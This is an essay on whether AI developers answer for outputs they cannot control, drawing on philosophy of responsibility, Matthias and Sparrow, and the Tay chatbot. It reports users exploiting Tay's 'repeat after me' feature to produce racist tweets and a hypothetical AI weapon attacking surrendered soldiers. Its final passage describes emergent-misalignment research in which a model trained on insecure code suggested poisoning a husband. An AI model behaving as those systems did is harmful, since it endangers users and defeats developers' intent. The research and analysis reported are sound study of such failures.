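# Developer responsibility for outcomes that cannot be reliably controlled or modified

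## What responsibility relates, and why it seems to require the power to change the outcome

Developer responsibility is the question of what the makers of a technology must answer for, to whom, and under which rules. A car manufacturer answers for a faulty brake because it could have designed the brake better, tested it longer or recalled the car. Most products fit this pattern, but artificial intelligence (AI) fits it badly. Developers of large language models, which are programs that generate text by calculating what is likely to come next, cannot predict what a model will write for a particular user. They also cannot correct one bad answer and be certain that it will not return in other words. The developers decided to build and release the model, but nobody decided that it would write a particular harmful sentence.

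Philosophers of technology, particularly in Germany and the Netherlands, worked on this kind of problem well before language models existed. Two of their ideas matter for AI developers. Responsibility is a relation, so a claim about it is incomplete unless it includes who answers to whom and for what. Responsibility also seems to require the power to change the outcome, since it seems unfair to hold people to account for something they could not have changed. The relation is the better starting point, because what people must have been able to change depends on what they are answering for.

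### What the word covers

Causal responsibility means only having brought something about, so even rocks and weather can have it. *Responsibility, prudence and health promotion* gives the example of a person who thrashes around during a seizure and injures somebody. The person caused the injury, but few people would blame them for it. Moral responsibility involves blame or praise. Role responsibility consists of the tasks that come with a job, an office or a position such as parent. Legal responsibility depends on what the law prescribes and often takes the form of liability, which is a duty to compensate or to bear a sanction.

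Someone can meet one of these kinds of responsibility and fail another in the same case. Hans Lenk, a philosopher at Karlsruhe, discusses the Ford Pinto, an American small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank tore open in rear-end collisions. In his account, in the lectures that Maring (2009) collected in *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie*, the company decided against a plastic buffer because it would have cost eleven dollars a car. Lenk finds that the engineers did not breach their role responsibility, since they followed the firm's instructions. He finds that they did fail morally in a certain sense, because they neither kept up their criticism nor told the public about the defect. He leaves open whether one may demand heroism of employees with families to feed.

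Liability can also exist without the other kinds of responsibility. Parents may have to pay for what their young children break, and under strict liability a claimant does not need to prove fault. Lenk, in *What is Responsibility?* (2006), mentions a principle of Japanese environmental law that attributes damage using the statistical association between pollution and nearby factories. He accepts this as a possible legal strategy, but it does not demonstrate moral guilt, which in his view seems to require causation and either conscious motivation or at least negligence.

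Responsibility can also be backward-looking, which means answering for what has happened, or forward-looking, which means having a duty to see to what will happen. Lawyers tend to concentrate on the first, but *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* reports the legal scholar Peter Cane's view that the second is equally important, because the law also serves to prevent bad conduct.

Blame normally requires that somebody did something wrong, and one way of doing wrong is to neglect a forward-looking responsibility. *The Food Warden*, an article on synthetic biology, takes this link from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and adds Robert Goodin's distinction between duties, which prescribe actions, and responsibilities, which prescribe outcomes. The distinction matters in practice when makers only partly control their technology. An engineer can fulfil a duty to inspect a dam every spring whatever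 the weather, but an engineer who is responsible for the dam holding may do everything well and still fail.

### From three places to six

To Lenk's knowledge, the Polish logician I. M. Bochenski was the first philosopher to treat responsibility explicitly as a relation in the sense of formal logic. The relation must link at least two items and probably three, since somebody (S) is responsible for something (A) to someone (O), much as "gives" links a giver, a gift and a recipient. The two-place version, "S is responsible for A", is only a part of the three-place one.

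Lenk thought Bochenski was right but could have gone further. Lenk and Maring (1996), in *Technikbewertung*, list six places. Somebody is responsible for something, to an addressee, before a body that judges or imposes sanctions, by reference to a norm, and within a field of action. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry on the German debate, gives an example from driving. A motorist (the bearer) is responsible for stopping at traffic lights (the object) to other motorists and pedestrians (the addressees), under the supervision of the police or the courts (the judge), in relation to the traffic laws (the norm), when driving (the field). The same person may fill two places, such as addressee and judge.

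In his chapter in Maring's volume, the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl instead arranges the places in a matrix of seven rows: who answers, for what act or product, for which consequences, on the ground of which values or rules, before whom, when, and how. Each row has three options, and a type of responsibility combines one option from each row, which gives 2,187 possible combinations. Liability, for example, combines an individual, an act, foreseeable consequences, state laws, a court, a judgement after the event, and a bearer whom others call to account. The philosopher of technology Katinka Waelbers credits Ropohl with a list of six places, which she applies in her own work.

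| Place in the relation | Bochenski | Lenk and Maring | Six elements used by Waelbers | Ropohl's matrix in Maring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | yes | yes | subject | who |
| Object | yes | yes | object | what |
| Consequences | no | part of the object | consequences | for which effects |
| Addressee | yes | yes | petitioner | no separate row |
| Judge | no | yes | no separate element | before whom |
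| Norm | no | yes | moral norms | on what ground |
| Time | no | no | time perspective | when |
| Field of action | no | yes | no | no |
| Manner | no | no | no | how |

Five elements are enough to describe an AI developer's responsibility: who is responsible, to whom, for what, over what period, and under which norms. The responsible party may answer to the person harmed or to the court that hears the complaint, and naming both is useful when they differ.

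When nobody fills the place of the bearer, talk of responsibility turns into exhortation. Lenk objects for this reason to general talk of "the responsibility" of scientists or of technology. In *Technology assessment*, Grunwald answers sociologists who make a stronger version of this objection. They hold that science, business, law and politics each run by their own logic and that no central authority steers technology. Ethics therefore has no addressee, meaning an actor who ought to do something (Lenk's "bearer"), and can only issue empty appeals. Grunwald concedes that this diminishes the individual engineer, but he denies that it makes an ethics of technology impossible, since such an ethics need not concentrate on individuals.

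Responsibility can also fail when there is no judge to answer to. Ropohl describes a former head of development at a construction company who recognised in 1973, eight years before the accident, that a congress hall his firm had helped to build needed repairs. He warned the board several times, orally and in writing. The firm told him to keep quiet, and he eventually took early retirement. He did not want to alarm the public, and there was no neutral body that could have intervened discreetly. The bearer, the object and the norm were clear enough, but nobody outside the firm was in a position to demand an answer.

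A claim of responsibility is only a causal claim unless it specifies the norms that apply. It also needs to specify a period, since otherwise it leaves open whether a developer answers for a product only on the day of release or for as long as anyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists this question among the field's open questions.

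### Waelbers's traffic barriers

Waelbers's own example is about traffic, not computers. A small committee in a wealthy neighbourhood complained about traffic, and the city council gave the matter to a civil servant. He ordered barriers throughout the neighbourhood and promised to assess the situation in a year. He then found that many drivers were avoiding the main road, which often jammed, by driving through a poorer area where many young families lived. There were significantly more accidents there, and children had been killed while playing.

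Ropohl's first element, the subject, is already hard to identify. Waelbers names the drivers, the civil servant, the council and the parents as candidates, and one could add the committee that started the affair. The object may be the order to build, the results of that order, or the attitude behind it, such as a failure to ask where the cars would go. The petitioners are the families in the poorer area, whereas the civil servant had been dealing with petitioners in the ordinary sense, the residents who complained. The consequences are the diverted traffic and the deaths, which prompted the question of responsibility.

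When looking back, Waelbers thinks it may be wiser to solve the problem than to search for a culprit. But she does not want to give up on responsibility when looking ahead, because that would encourage a trial-and-error attitude, or worse. The civil servant may have complied with every town-planning rule, yet the council may still have secured quiet for well-to-do citizens while leaving others worse off.

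She then asks why it is so hard to fill the first place. The traditional models, in her analysis, share four preconditions:

1. The actor acted himself or herself.
2. The actor acted freely and willingly.
3. The actor knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
4. The actor knew, or could have known, the relevant norms and values.

Her argument that technology undermines all four relies on the idea of mediation, which she takes mainly from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A device alters what people do and even their goals. A speed bump makes drivers slow down even when no police officer is present and the officials who ordered it are long gone.

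She challenges the first precondition with the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a technology that no one of them seems to have caused the outcome, and artefacts also contribute but can never be blameworthy. Her example is a castle staircase at Bad Bentheim, which was built irregularly to slow attackers and on which tourists now stumble. She challenges the second because existing technology limits what designers can do. Keyboard makers, for example, keep the QWERTY layout because software, hardware and typing courses all presuppose it. Her example against the third is asbestos, which builders welcomed as fire protection decades before anyone realised that it could cause cancer. Finally, technology changes the norms themselves. Screening embryos for intelligence would provoke indignation today, but if it became cheap and everybody did it, parents might come to feel obliged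 to do it.

These reasons differ in strength. On the problem of many hands, Lenk replies that people who act together bear co-responsibility, and that no one's share shrinks because others have one too, although he admits that it is difficult to say how this works in large organisations. The keyboard example shows constraint that falls far short of coercion. Debatin, in *Verantwortung*, treats freedom of action as a matter of degree that grows with the number and quality of the real options, and a manufacturer who can choose between a conventional keyboard and an unpopular alternative still has two options. The asbestos example is the most serious, but it excuses only those who acted before the evidence was available. Changing values hardly affect the traffic case, since people could already object to the deaths of children under the older values.

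The example also contains some tension. Waelbers says that no one could have foreseen the outcome, but later asks whether the civil servant researched how drivers would behave once the original route was closed. If a brief look at a road map would have revealed the detour, the outcome was foreseeable and the third precondition held after all. Her own proposal partly removes the difficulty by changing what people are responsible for. Under what she calls social role responsibility, people answer less for the consequences themselves and mainly for their effort to imagine those consequences and examine their own role, an effort they can make deliberately even when they can't control the result.

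### The intentional-modifiability condition

None of the four preconditions quite expresses the thought that people answer only for what they could have altered deliberately. "Intentional-modifiability condition" is a convenient name for it, though not an established one. Let S be the bearer, o the outcome and T the period in which S could act. The condition then states that S is responsible for o only if there was an action a and a time t within T such that:

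- (i) S was able to do a at t;
- (ii) S could have done a for the purpose of changing o; and
- (iii) if S had done a at t, o would have been different.

This condition is necessary, but meeting it does not by itself make anyone guilty. The second clause excludes merely accidental power. Suppose a neighbour's chat at the garden gate would have delayed one of the drivers in Waelbers's story by a minute, and the child would then have crossed safely. The neighbour could have changed the outcome by acting otherwise, but she had no way of delaying the driver in order to save that child.

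Several German authors come close to the condition without stating it in full. Lenk's chapter in Maring's volume opens with Albert Schweitzer's remark that people cannot answer for a technology they cannot master. Lenk considers this only partly right, and too sweeping. He accepts it for technology that people cannot control at all. But he argues that they can, and sometimes must, answer for technology they control relatively well, though not absolutely, because absolute safety does not exist and humanity could not give up technology without catastrophe. He therefore still ties responsibility to control, but requires less control.

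Ropohl starts from the Roman principle that nobody has a duty beyond their abilities, and concludes that the responsibility of persons and institutions reaches no further than their power to act. He writes that no single driver in a motorway jam is responsible for it in the strict sense of having been able to prevent it. He holds the maker of a product with one specialised purpose fully responsible for the consequences of its use. The makers of a general-purpose product, however, can neither foresee nor determine what buyers will do with it. A diesel engine, for example, may end up in a bulldozer or in a vehicle that launches rockets. Ropohl holds that such makers cannot answer for misuse, though they can make the product more resistant to misuse they can foresee. A language model is about as general-purpose as a product can be, so this argument favours developers. But it concerns what users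 do with an engine that works as designed, and is less relevant to a machine that misbehaves in ordinary use.

Grunwald rejects the related claim that ethics has nothing to assess when nobody can predict the consequences of technology. He calls it a sham argument, because people can discuss the purposes of a development from the start, and because deciding which risks are reasonable is itself an ethical matter. He leaves open what follows when people can predict a harm but cannot alter it. Reinhardt (2024) discusses language models directly in *Sprachmodelle, Wahrhaftigkeit und die soziale Natur des Wissens* and does not make responsibility depend on control over outputs. She argues that people set the purposes for which they build a technology, and that one can assess those purposes and the design ethically. Waelbers describes the interplay of people and technology as unpredictable and not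 malleable, and takes this as a reason to judge effort.

The broader control condition is easier to meet. *Responsibility, prudence and health promotion* requires that the agent could control her actions, which the person having a seizure could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires some influence on the event. The civil servant satisfies both versions for every death in the poorer area, since he ordered the barriers freely and they altered the flow of traffic. This does not establish that he could have prevented a particular accident on purpose. Andreas Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for a harm but no person meets the conditions, also depends on how much control one requires.

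The knowledge condition, by contrast, requires that the agent foresaw the outcome or should have foreseen it. The engineer in Ropohl's story knew that the hall needed repair but lacked the power to have it repaired. The early builders who used asbestos were free to leave it out but had no idea that they should. A person can hardly act in order to prevent a harm they have no conception of, so clause (ii) seems to require knowledge too. To keep the conditions separate, one should read the clause as requiring only that a suitable means would have been available to S if S had thought of the purpose.

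These conditions also tend to be met at different times, as David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology whom Waelbers cites, pointed out. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, it has become much harder to change.

### How developers train a language model, and what they can change

Developers begin with a neural network, a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. They split documents into tokens, which are short sequences of letters, and turn these into numerical values. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across an enormous body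 of text, which Reinhardt describes as billions of documents. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, for instance to make it answer questions politely.

The result is a set of probabilities for the next token after every possible beginning of a text. It contains no list of finished sentences from which a developer could delete one. When a user types a question, the program typically draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A different draw near the start can change the whole answer, so the same question may receive two different replies. Developers can remove most of this variation by having the program always choose the most probable token. The model is still not predictable, because a small change in the user's wording may alter the answer and nobody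 can try every wording in advance. Reinhardt contrasts such systems with written arithmetic, where a correct procedure necessarily leads to the solution, whereas a statistical model's output is only probable and may be false.

A developer may therefore try to change things at three levels: the single output, the model's tendency to produce outputs of that sort, and the decision to train, release or withdraw the model. Waelbers's example has the same three levels. No official could have deliberately prevented a particular collision, but officials could have reduced the number of collisions, for example with speed bumps in the poorer area, and they could have refused to build the barriers or taken them down.

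Developers have little control over any single output. A filter can block a sentence they have already thought of, but they normally learn of a harmful answer after a user has received it. They have more control over how often the model gives a type of answer, but this control is inexact. Fine-tuning can make a type of answer rarer without eliminating it, and because the same parameters contribute to many answers, it may also have unintended effects on other behaviour. Whether this satisfies clause (iii) depends on how strictly one reads the clause. An intervention that halves the frequency of a harmful answer would have reduced the total number of such answers, but it might not have spared a given victim.

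Bochenski's formula suits this middle level. According to Lenk, he held people responsible for an outcome if they supplied a sufficient condition for it. Someone who supplied only a necessary condition is at best responsible "for the probability of the conditioned". The example is Otto Hahn, the chemist who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann, and whom Lenk does not hold personally responsible for the atomic bomb. A developer who releases a model similarly supplies something without which the harmful answer would not exist, while the user's question and the random draw supply the rest. The formula also fits because training produces probabilities. But the comparison with Hahn is too favorable to developers in one respect, because he was in no position to predict the chain reaction, whereas a company that tests its model before release has at least some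 measurements of what the model tends to do.

The decision to release a model is the only thing developers fully control, at least until they have released it. Ropohl's chapter in Maring similarly advises engineers to modify a project that might have unacceptable consequences, and to give it up if no improvement is feasible. Control over that earlier decision allows what philosophers call tracing, which means holding someone responsible for something they could not control at the time because of an earlier choice they did control. The standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly but could have stayed sober.

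The intentional-modifiability condition excuses developers from nearly everything their models write if it is applied to single outputs, but from almost nothing if it is applied to the release. Any harm from a product would not have occurred if the product had never been released, as is also true of kitchen knives. Withdrawing a product also removes its benefits, which was Lenk's point against Schweitzer. Because developers can withhold a model, they must answer for the decision to release it. Whether they decided badly depends on the other elements of the responsibility relation, especially the norms that applied and the kind of harm they had reason to expect at the time.

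## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible, tested on Microsoft's Tay

A developer who can withhold a product may still be unable to control everything it does after release. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for what the developer cannot control. The argument goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose examples of learning machines were lifts, robot dogs and a vehicle on Mars. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Tay is a useful test of both arguments because it kept learning after launch and published messages that nobody at Microsoft had wanted.

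### Matthias's premises

Matthias's argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for their behaviour and its consequences only if they have control over them. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and operators who use it as specified take over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
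3. A learning machine alters its own rules while it is working, so its manufacturer can no longer predict or check what it will do in a given situation.
4. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack, because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without these machines, since simpler programs cannot manage traffic or explore planets.

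Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap.

He uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility normally passes between maker and user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that worked properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility doesn't require a written manual because everybody knows what candles do.

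Matthias argues from the history of programming that control is disappearing. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any error. In an expert system, which stores knowledge as explicit rules, programmers may not know in what order the computer applies the rules, but they can still read and change them. A neural network contains no such rules, so its makers can only feed it test inputs and observe the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself to their results, also removes the boundary between training and use. Such a machine has to make errors to improve, so its maker must permit them.

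Today's language models fit only part of this description. Nobody can work out their behaviour from their parameters, but developers usually keep those parameters fixed after release, so the model does not change with every conversation. Tay was closer to the machines Matthias described.

### Matthias's four machines

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum. But Matthias finds it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this delay, because it could not have predicted or averted it.

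He also imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and later falls into a hole. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading information itself. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

The remaining example, a program that checks for lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available, supports Matthias less well. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would more often alarm healthy people. Matthias says the programmer did the best he could, but the designers deliberately chose in advance which kind of error would be more common, even though they could not know which patients it would affect.

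The lift shows where the argument depends on the intentional-modifiability condition. The manufacturer freely designed and sold the lift that caused the delay, so it had some control over what happened. It escapes responsibility only if responsibility also requires having been able to prevent this delay on purpose. Matthias therefore applies the condition to single outputs, and the word "averted" adds it to a separate point about prediction.

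The condition itself also faces a counterexample. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, yet both are clearly responsible for it. Without an exception for such cases, a developer could excuse a harmful reply by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same one. Beckers instead asks whether the action caused the outcome and whether the agent believed another action would have made the outcome less likely.

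Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion broader than his premises support. Strict liability can still require a manufacturer to compensate the people harmed, even if nobody is to blame.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for the attack, for instance that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

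Programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. A system that learns from experience may also do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

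Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible for any deaths that result. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer could then be punished for decisions that someone or something else made.

Sparrow argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering which people would take seriously. If a machine could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be as troubling as sending a soldier. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility.

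Sparrow's last step is the moral premise that enemies and their families are owed somebody who answers for each death. He concludes that armies must not use weapons that typically leave nobody to do so, whereas Matthias thought that society could not give up learning machines. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) calls Sparrow's conclusion the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow doubts that armies would keep requiring human approval for every attack (an early version of what others call meaningful human control), because the pace of combat would favour weapons that do not wait for it.

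The officer in this argument is in the same position as the lift manufacturer. The officer controlled the order to send the weapon but not the particular attack, and Sparrow excuses the officer only by applying the modifiability condition to the attack. Sparrow concedes that if autonomy means only that a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict, the comparison with artillery may be close enough that the officer remains responsible.

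That concession covers chatbots. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model does not commit to one answer over another when it randomly draws the next token, and that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Part of his case depends on disputed views about meaning. But if we accept only the narrower point that a random draw is not a decision, Sparrow's argument gives no reason to excuse a company that launches a chatbot.

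### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on 23 March 2016. It imitated a teenage girl, and PhillyVoice, a local news site, reports that the company aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), its program analysed the tweets people sent it and incorporated their language. Its profile said it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it had posted tweets denying the Holocaust and supporting genocide. Microsoft shut it down early the next day, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline*. By then, Scherer writes, Tay had sent nearly 100,000 tweets.

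It is less clear how much of this Tay had learned. Scherer writes that Tay first repeated hostile users' remarks and then began to produce similar ones unprompted. PhillyVoice reports that members of the message board 4chan were believed to have exploited a "repeat after me" function. Tay also replied to an MIT Technology Review reporter's harmless tweet about pop singers with a crude remark about rape.

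The difference matters because Matthias's argument covers only remarks that came from the learning itself. A function that repeats whatever a user types is an ordinary design choice, and its designers can predict that it will repeat an insult.

The reports also differ on Microsoft's precautions. WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) notes that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" and that Tay apparently lacked this safeguard. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay. All three accounts could be true if the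 filters covered some subjects but left large gaps.

Microsoft's account of who was to blame changed within two days. In one emailed statement, it said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Snopes, *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay*, 2016). In another, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills (TechRadar, *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*). On Friday, Lee said he was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016) and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time" (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, 2017).

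As Lee worded it, Microsoft was responsible for failing, before launch, to foresee the attack, not for the tweets. He so accepted blame for something the company could have done differently, and avoided the question of who answers for each tweet.

Lee also promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, the company accidentally put it back on Twitter during a test, and it posted tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft was responsible for that second release, regardless of how Tay learned.

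### How much Microsoft could have changed

Tay weakens Matthias's premise about supervision. Miller and colleagues argue that a professional team should at least have had people monitor Tay for its first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. The second claim is true only if the monitors checked each tweet before publication, which they could have done. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per tweet, a dozen people working at any one time can read 100,000 tweets in a day. The replies would have come more slowly, but Microsoft could have blocked individual tweets, which is the kind of control that Matthias thought learning machines had taken away.

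This answer does not work for larger systems. Reviewing 10 million conversations a day at ten seconds each would take more than 1,100 people working around the clock, and most conversations take longer than ten seconds to read. Matthias's point about the cost of supervision is therefore much stronger for a popular chatbot than for Tay.

Tay is also a poor example of a machine that society cannot do without. Microsoft wanted to study how people converse, and Miller and colleagues describe safer ways to do that, such as an experiment with volunteers and controlled input. They mention Candid, a social network whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the most negative ones. That software also had to learn from conversation, but it didn't publish posts of its own.

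### Tracing the tweets to the launch

Even if nobody could have stopped a particular tweet, Microsoft chose to launch Tay, and under tracing that choice would make the company responsible for the tweets. Matthias considers a similar argument in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Sparrow also considers whether an officer can be blamed for accepting the risk of sending out a weapon, but he rejects this basis for blame once the weapon is autonomous enough.

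Tracing has a well-known weakness. Drunk drivers are responsible because they knew, when they started drinking, what drunk drivers tend to do. But if someone had no reason to expect the harm when they made the earlier choice, they have an excuse for that choice too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but it is harder to decide whether he was negligent then.

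Miller and colleagues answer that developers of learning software should expect to be surprised. In their view, Microsoft may not have anticipated this attack, but it should have anticipated that Tay might behave in unexpected ways. They adapt a legal proverb to say that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse for whoever releases it. In 2008 the same three authors had already called such ignorance an ethical lapse in itself, shared by developers, buyers, trainers and anyone else who deploys the program.

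This seems too strict. Any new product might do something unexpected, so if that possibility were enough, developers would be responsible for all harm, however strange. A more defensible standard would make developers responsible only for the kinds of harm they should have foreseen. A drunk driver can be responsible without foreseeing which pedestrian will be hit, and Microsoft could be responsible without foreseeing particular tweets.

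By that standard Microsoft had little excuse. Scherer thinks nobody familiar with social media should have been surprised, and the Associated Press report *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016), published in the Inquirer, sums up one AI expert's reaction as "Duh!". Accidents often seem obvious in hindsight, so such comments alone are weak evidence. The prepared replies are better evidence because they show that the designers had thought about offensive answers on sensitive subjects before launch. Miller and colleagues also recall that Google's photo service had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas in 2015, the year before Tay. Tracing therefore works for Tay, but it would fail for a model that misbehaved in a way no competent developer had reason to expect.

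### Whether there is a gap to fill

Some critics deny that there is a gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that such weapons are not wrong in principle. On this view, Sparrow was wrong to look for one person who bears all the responsibility, because several people may each bear some.

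Sharing responsibility worked less well for Tay's users. Those who deliberately fed it racist remarks did something wrong, regardless of what Microsoft should have done. But Scherer points out that a learned remark may have thousands of sources that are hard to trace, and that people may teach a machine something bad without meaning to. He also gives two reasons for leniency towards designers: rules of politeness vary with place and situation, and a program that cannot learn bad things may not learn good ones either. Still, he expects the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. He warns that responsibility may be hard to assign when separate groups build the parts of a system in different places, often out of sight. That difficulty did not arise with Tay, because one well-known company built, named and launched it.

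Someone can also close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. Lee's apology resembled this, but it came after the event and covered only the failure of foresight. A promise made before launch would give the people harmed someone to complain to, but it would not show that the volunteer had done anything wrong.

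### One harmful reply in 100,000 conversations

An invented example separates what developers can change from what they cannot. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 conversations, and that people hold 10 million conversations with it a day. The expected number of harmful replies is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 a day.

The developer then retrains the model and removes 90% of them. The rate falls to one in a million, which leaves 10 a day.

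Nobody at the company could have identified any one of the original hundred replies in advance and prevented it. But the company could retrain the model in order to reduce the number of such replies, and it did, by 90 a day or 32,850 a year. The number of replies therefore meets the intentional-modifiability condition, although no single reply does.

The same distinction applies to the knowledge condition. If the conversations are independent of one another, even the retrained model will go a whole day without a harmful reply only about once in 22,000 days, or 60 years. The developer can therefore be practically certain that somebody will receive a harmful reply tomorrow, without knowing who.

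Matthias anticipated this kind of answer in another footnote, where he considers the statistic that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He replies that it is no guarantee against errors and "therefore not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that it is no guarantee, but his conclusion does not follow, because a statistic that cannot guarantee a given person's safety can still show that a developer left a hundred people a day exposed when it could have left ten. Beckers's definition covers this failure, since it depends on whether the agent believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely.

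Suppose the developer could have retrained the model cheaply and did not. Whether a particular victim can claim that retraining would have saved them depends on what causes the harmful replies. If certain questions reliably trigger them, engineers could put the victim's question to a retrained model and see whether it still gives the harmful reply. For about nine victims in ten, it would not. If the harmful replies are instead unlucky random draws, even the old model would almost always give a harmless reply on a second attempt, so the test can't show that retraining would have saved the victim. A court could still make the developer pay for 90% of the total damage, much as the Japanese pollution rule that Lenk mentions attributes harm by statistical association.

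The example narrows Matthias's claim but doesn't refute it. He is wrong if he means that developers of unpredictable machines are responsible for none of the harm, because they are responsible for harm they could reasonably have reduced. But once the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, only withdrawing the model would prevent the remaining ten replies. If the model's benefits justify keeping it available, nobody may be to blame for those replies.

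John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are real and tolerable. Matthias gives this view some support, since he thinks nobody is responsible when a technician steering a Mars vehicle by remote control, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, loses it in a sandstorm. He thinks society simply bears the loss. Sparrow also accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical.

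The ten daily replies, like the loss of the vehicle, could happen without anyone being careless. But in the Mars case the public pays for its own space programme, whereas a chatbot's developer earns money from the product while other people suffer the harm. The developer can also predict about 3,650 harmful replies a year, which makes them hard to describe as accidents. A gap in blame is easier to tolerate here if the developer compensates the people harmed, so that they do not bear the losses from a product that benefits everybody else.

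The calculation also assumes that the rate of harmful replies stays the same after release, but Tay's could change. Microsoft studied Tay with diverse groups of users. A coordinated group trying to provoke racist remarks could make them far more frequent than Microsoft would have expected from its studies. A developer that measures one harmful reply in 100,000 therefore also needs to know how many of its test users were trying to provoke one.

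## Narrow training that produced broad misbehaviour

Users deliberately provoked some of Tay's worst tweets. In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues described language models that gave malicious answers even to harmless questions, although the researchers had only trained them to write computer code with security flaws. They named the effect emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" behaviour conflicts with what a model's developers intend or with people's interests, and "emergent" behaviour is something the developers did not aim for and could not predict from the training data or method. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The result is a good test of the knowledge condition because it surprised even the researchers.

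### The insecure-code experiments

Betley calls the discovery "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). His team was studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. Afterwards, the model described itself as risk-seeking, although the examples never contained the word "risk".

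For the next experiment, the researchers collected 6,000 programming requests, each followed by a reply with a security flaw that the text did not point out. The model trained on these examples wrote insecure code, as intended, and rated the security of that code at 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40, which led the researchers to test it further. It refused to give them a napalm recipe. They then tried ordinary questions. When they wrote as someone who had had enough of their husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

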